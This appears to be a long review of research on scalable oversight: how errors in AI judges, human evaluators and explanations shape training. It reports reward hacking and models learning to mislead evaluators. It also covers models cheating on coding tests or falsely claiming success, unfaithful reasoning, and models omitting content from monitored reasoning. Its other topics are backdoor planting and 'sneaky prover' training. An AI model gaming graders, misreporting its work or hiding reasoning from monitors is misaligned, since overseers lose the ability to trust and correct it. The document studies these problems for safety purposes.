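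The decline in this example depends on the judge rejecting a few right answers. If it passed them all, invented statistics would keep their share but not gain on right answers. But real models don't learn about each kind of answer separately. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which the share of accepted errors grows even though the judge never rejects a right answer. For example, this can happen when whatever makes right answers more likely also makes the accepted errors more likely.

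Moya and colleagues also prove that developers can't find the problem from the training record, however complete it is. The record contains the questions, the answers and the judge's verdicts, and these would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. To tell the two cases apart, developers need information about correctness that doesn't come from the judge.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving considers a judge who is wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people normally ask. Trained models may steer towards unusual questions that the judge mostly gets wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee safety.

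### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers can test this in mathematics and programming, where they know the right answers and can add errors to the judge on purpose. The judge in these experiments is usually a program. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts the effect of random errors from one number:

J = share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed

If J is positive, training improves accuracy and the errors only slow the improvement. If J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Both judges in the example above have a J of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so J alone cannot predict the result when errors are systematic. Experts may also have a positive J averaged over all questions but a negative one on questions where they share a misconception, and a model that can recognise those questions will learn the experts' mistake.

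Models can often tolerate many random errors in a judge's verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect judges. In one, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after training without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that random error rates of up to 20% lowered performance on programming tasks by less than one percentage point, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. This tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, though the theory predicts that it should only have learned more slowly.

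Systematic errors can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. In some runs the judge accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under an accurate judge. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The models had learned to do more than insert a word. Those rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like computer code, followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the damage depends mainly on how often the model already produces the rewarded behaviour and whether answers with that behaviour tend to be better or worse than the rest.

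In another comparison, one judge accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and a second accepted errors in only one direction. The second judge accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but models trained with it ended up worse, probably because the training taught them to err consistently in that direction.

Rejecting right answers was usually less harmful than accepting wrong ones. When the judge rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The model could get around that error and still be right, but when a judge accepts a wrong answer, training gives the model no incentive to find a better one.

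*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that the model exploited a flaw in the judge more when the flaw affected more questions. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. This helps explain why recurring errors have such a strong effect on training. An ordinary model uses the same parameters for every question, so a trick it learns on one can spread to the others.

Language models that act as judges have exploitable flaws even when nobody adds them deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning. By the end, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained consisted of the words "Thought Process:". This is reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. A person would notice these outputs immediately, but might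 not notice if a model had learned to exploit weaknesses in human judgment.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question, which is now a few years old and used models that are small by current standards. The experiment compared models before and after training on human approval or a substitute for it, and people judged the answers within a time limit.

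In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The stories came from the same collection that Bowman and colleagues used. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

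The researchers trained the story model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' preferences. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests people had written in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
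|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects more convincing wrong answers. In the first case, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

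The trained story model invented more plausible evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote convoluted programs that were hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

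Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The reward model for the story task never received the story, so it could not have identified a correct answer. The model in training received only the opening, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

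Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on chatbot users' preferences with a newer model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The truncation was milder in the programming task, where it affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

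In a reply included in the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues said that training software commonly truncates long texts, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Some real oversight does work this way, but that doesn't explain why the answering model couldn't read the story either. The story results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often earn approval by being right. They are more relevant to questions on which neither the model nor the judge can find the truth, because a persuasive argument may then be the only thing to reward.

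Later studies have found related effects in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a model judge graded medical answers against a checklist. When the judge was weak, the share of newly credited points that the answers did not deserve grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

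Standard checks may miss how a judge's mistakes change a model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) discusses a large model whose developers flagged reasoning about pleasing the grader in 27% of its training episodes. In their usual audits, the model still appeared as well behaved overall as the version they had started from. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that, in everyday use, current systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on difficult tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check. This is one user's experience, but it is consistent with training that rewarded work for looking good.

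### Errors in research by AI systems

Bowkis and colleagues worry about how this would affect safety research. One plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI agents do more and more of the research, with each generation helping to assess the next. The agents and their human colleagues would eventually have to estimate how likely a new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research have no hidden goals, and give five reasons why the errors would be harder to find than those in human research.

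If people train an AI system by rewarding research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones they miss. Human researchers also want approval, and many weak papers get through peer review, but training adjusts an AI system's behaviour to its judges much more directly. The experiments with systematic errors support this part of the argument, though most involved simple tasks.

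AI systems also make mistakes that people would not. For instance, an agent testing whether a model behaves deceptively might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model know it is being tested. A reviewer may never think to look for this kind of mistake. But some of these mistakes could be easier to see, because an unfamiliar mistake is less likely to match a misconception the reviewer already holds. Unfamiliar mistakes seem to me a bigger concern when training also removes the mistakes reviewers notice.

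Agents that share training data and parameters are also likely to make the same mistakes. If ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 10%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but some evidence suggests that AI systems are especially alike. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

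Agents can produce papers faster than people can read them, which pressures reviewers to hurry and makes hidden connections between papers harder to trace. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, but they would depend on its judgement about what to leave out.

The last reason is that some arguments may be beyond human understanding, perhaps because they use concepts that people don't have. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and the other four don't depend on it. If such arguments exist, giving reviewers more time would not solve the problem.

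Bowkis and colleagues also cite misconduct by models released in spring 2026. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models sometimes present failure as success, but not that people can't tell. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

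### When later results can correct the mistake

One reply is that science has progressed despite much bad individual judgement, including belief in the aether. Researchers who build on AI-produced research that contains an error may get results that don't fit and eventually find the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works in most fields. It works best when a false claim soon leads to a visible failure that people can recover from. If an agent falsely claims that a new method makes models learn faster, the next team to try it will find out. Much research on making AI more capable is like this, because developers can train a model, measure its performance and try again.

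Some safety research gets the same kind of correction. Researchers can test a method on a weak model, whose misbehaviour does little harm and is often easy to spot, and drop the method if it fails. It is harder to decide whether a method that worked on weak models will work on a much stronger one. The decisive test would be to give the stronger model the opportunity to cause serious harm, and if researchers were wrong about the method, they could find out too late for the correction to be useful.

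A mistaken safety assessment would not always end in disaster, because a developer could release a system gradually, restrict what it can do and learn from small failures. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for a system that behaves well until the stakes are high, since small failures might never appear. The reply from the history of science is stronger for less capable systems, or ones that fail often and openly.

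Even when correction is possible, it has to come often enough. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty judge and an accurate one during training. Using the accurate judge once every ten steps was mostly enough where accuracy had levelled off, but they needed it every second step where accuracy had collapsed. In most cases the models kept the behaviour that the faulty judge rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

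Moya and colleagues adjusted training using audits that revealed whether some of the accepted answers were actually correct. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. If experts share a misconception, though, an audit by the same experts would confirm the mistake, so the correction has to come from elsewhere, such as a new experiment or the eventual outcome.

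## Whether an explanation is easier to check than an answer

Most plans for supervising AI systems that outperform people assume that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Researchers disagree about how often this is true. An explanation could make it true more often, because it lets a judge check one step at a time instead of the whole answer. But in experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at spotting wrong ones.

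### The case that checking is easier

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. A computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. Computer scientists generalize this idea by defining P as the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP as the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

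In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, Leike argues that judging work is easier than producing it in many areas outside mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match even though few of them could play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Companies can judge their employees' work in far less time than the work takes. If they couldn't, Leike argues, promotions and firings would be more or less random, and companies that skipped performance reviews would do better than the rest.

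Leike's plan for AI-assisted evaluation relies on evaluating being easier than producing. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he imagines a model that writes an entire code base, too large for a person to review reliably. A second model reports a possible bug, naming the input that triggers it and the faulty line. The person might never have found the bug alone but can confirm it by checking that input and line. As long as evaluating stays easier, a person with an assistant has an advantage over a system about as capable as the assistant, and can supply a training signal for work the person couldn't judge unaided. Leike accepts that the assistant may miss some bugs and that it is hard to know when to trust it.

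In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the real quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Preparation can provide some of these properties. For instance, reading code is tedious, but someone with a thorough set of tests can quickly check any number of programs.

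Questions that divide the experts lack the first of these properties, and when a panel of experts shares a mistake, its verdicts are not closely linked to the quality of the answers. Wei also describes tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

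Leike's evidence from academic research is weaker than it looks. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the two committees in the 2021 experiment agreed on 77% of papers, and on 94% for the more prestigious presentation slots. The 94% is almost entirely due to chance, because both committees left nearly all the papers out of those slots, and choosing equally few at random would also have produced about 94% agreement. The 77% is better than chance, but its kappa is only 0.34, so reviewers spent about a hundredth of the effort of writing a paper and reached unreliable verdicts. Checking can take much less effort than doing the work and still not be accurate enough to train on.

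### The case that flaws stay hidden

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth says he thinks that Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, greatly overestimates how easy it is to verify a solution. Wentworth believes that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

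One product they argued about was the portable air conditioner. A unit with a single hose blows indoor air outside, and hot outdoor air then leaks in to replace it. Many buyers still give these machines top ratings, perhaps because the air right in front of the machine feels cool. The size of the flaw was hard to establish, even though anyone could buy a unit and measure it. One estimate put the efficiency loss at 20–30%, while a home test suggested that a unit with two hoses worked about twice as well.

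*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, also by Wentworth, applies the argument to safety research. If people delegate the research to an AI system, their own ignorance limits what they get back. An expert can profit by handing over something that looks right and hiding its problems. An honest expert can also fail, because client and expert may each wrongly believe they understand the other.

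In cryptography, learning to recognise a good design may have taken more work than producing one. In the discussion under Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what attacks a good cipher must withstand. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. Another participant replies that it is still easier to recognise a good cipher than to invent one, and easier to recognise an attack than to devise it. Both may be right, because people who have learned how to judge ciphers can use that knowledge on every later design, while a field that is still working out its standards has yet to do that learning.

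Another objection in the same discussion is that most proposals that look promising could be wrong. Suppose that 2^200 possible research proposals would look promising to a human reviewer, but only 2^100 of them are correct. A random one of these proposals then has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, and choosing the ones that look best won't help, since they all look good. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning would apply to any reviewer who can be fooled.

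How likely a persuasive proposal is to be wrong depends on how its author works as well as on how many bad proposals would pass review, because nobody draws proposals at random. If only the number of bad proposals mattered, almost everything human researchers wrote would also be persuasive and wrong, which is at best partly true. One participant thinks that fooling a reviewer is clearly easier than doing good work when the review is short, but that this soon changes when the review is long and includes well-informed critics.

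### Which properties a judge can check

Wei and one of the commenters on Wentworth's post both use software as an example and come to opposite conclusions. Wei points out that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. The commenter imagines paying a contractor for part of an app and receiving a large piece of code. Checking that it has no security holes is very difficult, and stating the requirements precisely enough for a program to verify them can take as much work as writing the code. They are talking about different properties of the same kind of product:

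| Work | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| A website | It loads and saves photos | It has no security hole |
| A fridge | It fits the kitchen and keeps food cold | It is the best choice for this buyer over many years |
| A diet | It meets a calorie limit | People who follow it are healthier in ten years |
| A research paper | An error that someone has pointed out is real | The paper contains no serious error |

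The columns differ in whether a single example can settle the question. One input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but no single input can prove that it has none. The halting problem is an extreme case, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, even though anyone can write a program that does.

That result is less discouraging for a client who can reject work. A client who asks for a program that stops can send back any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a simpler one. A commenter on Wentworth's post observes that good code reviewers do much the same. A reviewer can still miss a hidden flaw in work that seems clear. How much that matters depends on the damage the flaw could do, which may be tolerable for a photo website but not for the safety case for a powerful AI system.

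Checking is also easier when reviewers can try the product out. Leike leaves open whether his own argument holds when they can't. If reviewers suspect that a program contains malicious code, they can't simply run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw. A research proposal is also hard to test if its failure would show only years later or in a disaster.

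To check an explanation, a judge has to know what to look for. A shopper who doesn't know their own long-term preferences can't check even a detailed argument that a particular fridge would suit them best. Mathematics has precise definitions of the objects in its proofs, and participants in the discussion of Leike's proposal broadly agree that mathematics and physics are easier to check than most fields. Alignment research doesn't yet have comparable definitions for many of its central ideas. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, also regards conceptual research as harder to evaluate than work with a measurable score.

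Finally, how hard work is to check depends on how it was produced. Leike warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A reviewer who doesn't know about this technique would see nothing wrong with the training code. Training on a judge's verdicts can also make work harder to evaluate, even without any intent to deceive, because it favours the flaws that the judge misses.

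### What an explanation adds

An explanation replaces one large judgement with several smaller ones. Someone who couldn't have solved an equation may still be able to see that one line of the solution follows from the line before. Checking the steps exposes a wrong answer only if each step takes less knowledge to check than the whole answer, any explanation of a wrong answer must contain a flaw, and the judge can find that flaw.

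An explanation often doesn't reduce the knowledge needed to check an answer. For example, a doctor may explain a diagnosis by saying that a blood test shows a raised enzyme level, which suggests liver damage. The patient can confirm the number on the test report, but judging what it means takes nearly as much training as making the diagnosis.

A mathematical proof of a false statement must contain at least one invalid step, but an argument from evidence can reach a false conclusion even when every sentence in it is true. For example, a company might defend a drug by accurately describing three favourable trials and leaving out four unfavourable ones. A judge who checks only what the company wrote will approve the argument, and finding what is missing requires knowledge of the field.

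Finding the flaw is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an explanation has 20 steps. The judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps and catches a bad step 70% of the time, and accepts the explanation only if no step seems wrong. A sound explanation passes with probability 0.98^20, which is 67%. If one step is bad, the explanation passes only when the judge misses that step and raises no false alarm about the other 19, so the probability is 0.3 × 0.98^19, or 20%. Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

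| Conditions | Sound explanation passes | Flawed explanation passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, as described | 67% | 20% |
| 100 steps | 13% | 4% |
| 20 steps, judge rechecks objections and withdraws nine in ten false alarms | 96% | 29% |
| 20 steps, judge catches the bad step only 10% of the time | 67% | 61% |

With 100 steps, the judge rejects most sound explanations, although a sound explanation is still a little over three times as likely to pass as a flawed one. Rechecking lets nearly all the sound explanations pass, along with a few more flawed ones, assuming the judge never withdraws a correct objection. But no amount of rechecking helps much if the judge rarely notices the bad step, and the explanation then gives almost no information about the answer.

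Training a model can put its judge in that position. If the model learns to avoid every flaw the judge would catch, its remaining flawed explanations contain only flaws the judge misses. They would pass 68% of the time, slightly more often than sound ones, because they have one fewer sound step that the judge could wrongly flag.

The trust a judge can place in an explanation that passes also depends on how many explanations were sound before the check. With the original figures, if half of all explanations are sound, 77% of those that pass are sound. If only one in ten is sound, that share falls to 27%. Even if the judge is just as careful, a check that works well on easy questions can therefore give much less assurance on hard ones, where the model is wrong more often.

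A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most tests of oversight methods record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real mistake. In the original example, about one in eight rejections of a flawed explanation happens only because the judge objected to a sound step. When the judge catches just 10% of the bad steps, the figure is nearly three in four. A test that scored only verdicts would count all these rejections as correct.

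To measure such mistakes, Recchia and colleagues assembled long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. They also describe evidence that judging single steps is useful in mathematics. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people mark individual steps in models' solutions, and their published collection contains 800,000 marked steps. A system trained on such marks solved 78% of a set of competition-style problems, substantially more than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. It is an open question whether this carries over to medicine or law, where the steps are less distinct and people disagree more about what counts as an error.

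Requiring an explanation can also lead a judge to favor a worse answer. Recchia and colleagues imagine a model that has to predict the next word in a document. There may be good grounds for one word, drawn from many small patterns that the model can't explain, while another word is easier to defend. They raise this as a problem for debate between models, but it applies wherever a judge rewards the better argument. For example, a judge could reject a radiologist's correct impression of a scan in favor of a worse diagnosis with a neater justification.

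### How people respond to explanations

Experiments with people show how often these conditions hold. The useful measure is again J, the share of right answers that judges accept minus the share of wrong answers that they accept. In the original example, J is 0.67 − 0.20, or about 0.46 when calculated from the unrounded shares. An explanation that raises both shares equally leaves J unchanged, so judges accept more answers without getting better at telling right from wrong.

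In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people use advice from an AI system. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The system was about as accurate as they were. Some workers saw only its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation could be highlights on the words that had influenced the system, and for the logic questions it was an argument written by experts. The advice made workers more accurate than either they or the system were alone, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made workers more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong.

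Using a system about as accurate as the participants matters because when the system is much more accurate, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their score. It can then look as if the explanation taught them to judge answers.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers checked factual claims. Those with no help were right 59% of the time, those who read passages found by a search engine 73%, and those who read a chatbot's verdict and explanation 74%. The chatbot's readers took less than half as long as those who read search results. When the chatbot was wrong, however, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for those with search results on the same claims. Readers thus accepted about two thirds of the wrong explanations and 87% of the right ones, so they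 had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was internally, people's confidence became more realistic and they got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Readers benefited from information about the model's uncertainty without having to check its argument, but this works only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

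Explaining both sides might protect people from a one-sided argument. Si and colleagues showed readers a chatbot's case for and against each claim, which reduced their reliance on wrong explanations but did not significantly outperform search results. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar from an experiment with 192 participants. The questions had two possible answers and were hard for people without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half the participants read its arguments for both answers before talking to it, while the others started talking to it straight away.

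Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, but not overall. Some of the benefit may have come from making people more sceptical in general, which helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right. A participant who always agreed with the model would have scored 75% without catching any errors, so the total score is a poor measure of anyone's ability to oversee a model. In the second experiment, people grew more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

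Earlier research suggests that combining people and AI often gives poor results. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference. Combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Most of these systems were much weaker than current ones. A better model gives fewer wrong answers, but it probably also writes more convincing arguments for those that remain.

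### Explanations that point to something checkable

To account for these disappointing results, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps a person make a better decision only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Describing how the system reached its answer, or making the system easier to understand, doesn't do this by itself. They also think that most decision tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever the explanation.

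Explanations can make answers easier to check in some tasks, such as solving a maze. Finding a way through may take several minutes, but if the system draws its route on the maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, highlighting the word "refreshing" in a beer review shows which word influenced the system, but the reader still has to decide whether the reviewer liked the beer.

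A written explanation is easier to check when it points to evidence the reader can look up. If a model answers a question about a contract by quoting a clause and giving its page, the reader can find the clause. If the model only states that contracts of this type usually allow early termination, the reader has to trust it or already know the law. The quotation is better evidence, but looking it up confirms only that it is accurate. The model may still have chosen it unfairly, since another clause may override it.

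Access to the evidence is as important as the form of the explanation. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had the story but only three minutes to use it, and the trained model learned to invent plausible evidence. If the model had given quotations with page numbers, evaluators could have caught some inventions in seconds, but they would still have had to read much of the story to check a general claim about a character's motives. Similarly, a commenter on Wentworth's post describes reading a paper that claims a certain protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the result is basically correct, because the paper alone doesn't contain enough information.

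Legibility is how accurately a particular judge can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading their explanations. The same proof may be legible to a mathematician but not to a student, who can only judge whether it sounds confident. Ease of reading is a poor guide to legibility, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer harder to detect. Developers who want legible explanations therefore have to test whether judges reject the wrong ones, rather than rely on readers' ratings of clarity.

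### Whether the explanation is how the model reached its answer

A model's explanation may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right option was always "(A)", then asked a new question. The models tended to pick (A) even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models justified their choice by the content of the option and didn't mention the pattern in the examples.

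Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model can't solve a hard problem without this written reasoning, the reasoning must contain part of the computation, so it provides evidence of how the model solved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that this evidence is getting weaker. One AI model is commonly used to monitor another by reading its reasoning and actions, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are in decline. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), notes that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

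One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model in the test. For a problem within this range, a model could work out the answer without visible steps and then write a solution that played no part in finding the answer.

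The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often models omit such content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

None of this affects whether a mathematical proof is valid. Mathematicians often guess a result first and construct the proof later, and readers judge it by whether each step follows. The same is true of the route through the maze and of an input that crashes a program. If the explanation contains everything needed to establish the answer, and the judge can check it, it doesn't matter how the model found the answer. Even in the experiment with option (A), a careful reader could in principle have found the mistake in an argument for a wrong answer without knowing about the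 pattern.

The model's actual reasoning matters more when the judge has to take part of the case for an answer on trust. Suppose a model reviews 200 studies and writes a summary that describes five of them and concludes that, on balance, a treatment works. The judge can check those five studies but not how the model weighed the other 195. If the model settled on its conclusion because the user seemed to hope for it, the summary may describe the five studies accurately and still be misleading. A faithful record of the reasoning could reveal this, but an explanation written afterwards to support the conclusion probably wouldn't.

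Whether an explanation gives the model's real reason also matters when people use one answer to predict how the model will behave on the next. A medical model might recommend a lower dose and cite the patient's poor kidney function. A doctor can confirm that this is a good reason for this patient. But if the model was responding to the name of the clinic on the form, it may recommend the same lower dose to a patient from that clinic whose kidneys are healthy. By checking the explanation, the doctor can learn whether this recommendation is sound, but little about whether the next one will be.

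One participant in the discussion of Leike's proposal observed that people can often gain trust by showing how they think, because faking a whole train of thought is harder for them than faking a conclusion. The participant warned that an AI system may think so differently from people that inventing a human-sounding line of reasoning would be easier for it than following one. Judges of fuzzy tasks would then lose a source of evidence. When people can't check a research summary or a safety assessment step by step, they ask how its author reached the conclusion, and the model's account of that may be as hard to verify as the conclusion itself.

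## Training models to give explanations that can be checked

Researchers have tried to make models' explanations easier to check by training the model against a weaker checker and by having people mark each step of its reasoning. Both methods have worked in mathematics, where the answers are known. A 2026 proposal instead leaves the model unchanged and has the user question it under fixed rules. Training a model's private reasoning with the first two methods, rather than the explanations it writes for a reader, can teach it to hide what it is doing.

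### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its explanations worse. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

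To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, an idea that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. A helpful prover earns its reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it. Training goes in rounds:

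1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. They train the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, on a separate set of problems.
3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original state.

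The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score lies above the average for its batch:

| Role | Solution | Reward if the score is above average | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | The margin above average | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | Minus the margin | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | The margin above average | −1 |
| Sneaky | Right | Minus the margin | −1 |

When a wrong solution scores above average, the helpful prover therefore loses more the more convincing the solution is. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't fit the prover's role, but this worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover by its style without learning to find mistakes.

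The game has two goals from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means the helpful prover always produces a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. Real models achieve neither perfectly, so the researchers aimed for approximate versions.

Soundness is a stricter standard than a low error rate in an ordinary audit. It also covers wrong answers that a model has learned to write because they pass the check, like the invented statistics in the earlier example.

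### What checkers gained and what it cost

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Its early attempts often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were almost entirely sound, with one subtle flaw, such as translating the problem into the wrong equation. The researchers also trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. Verifiers built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the initial round, at least within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

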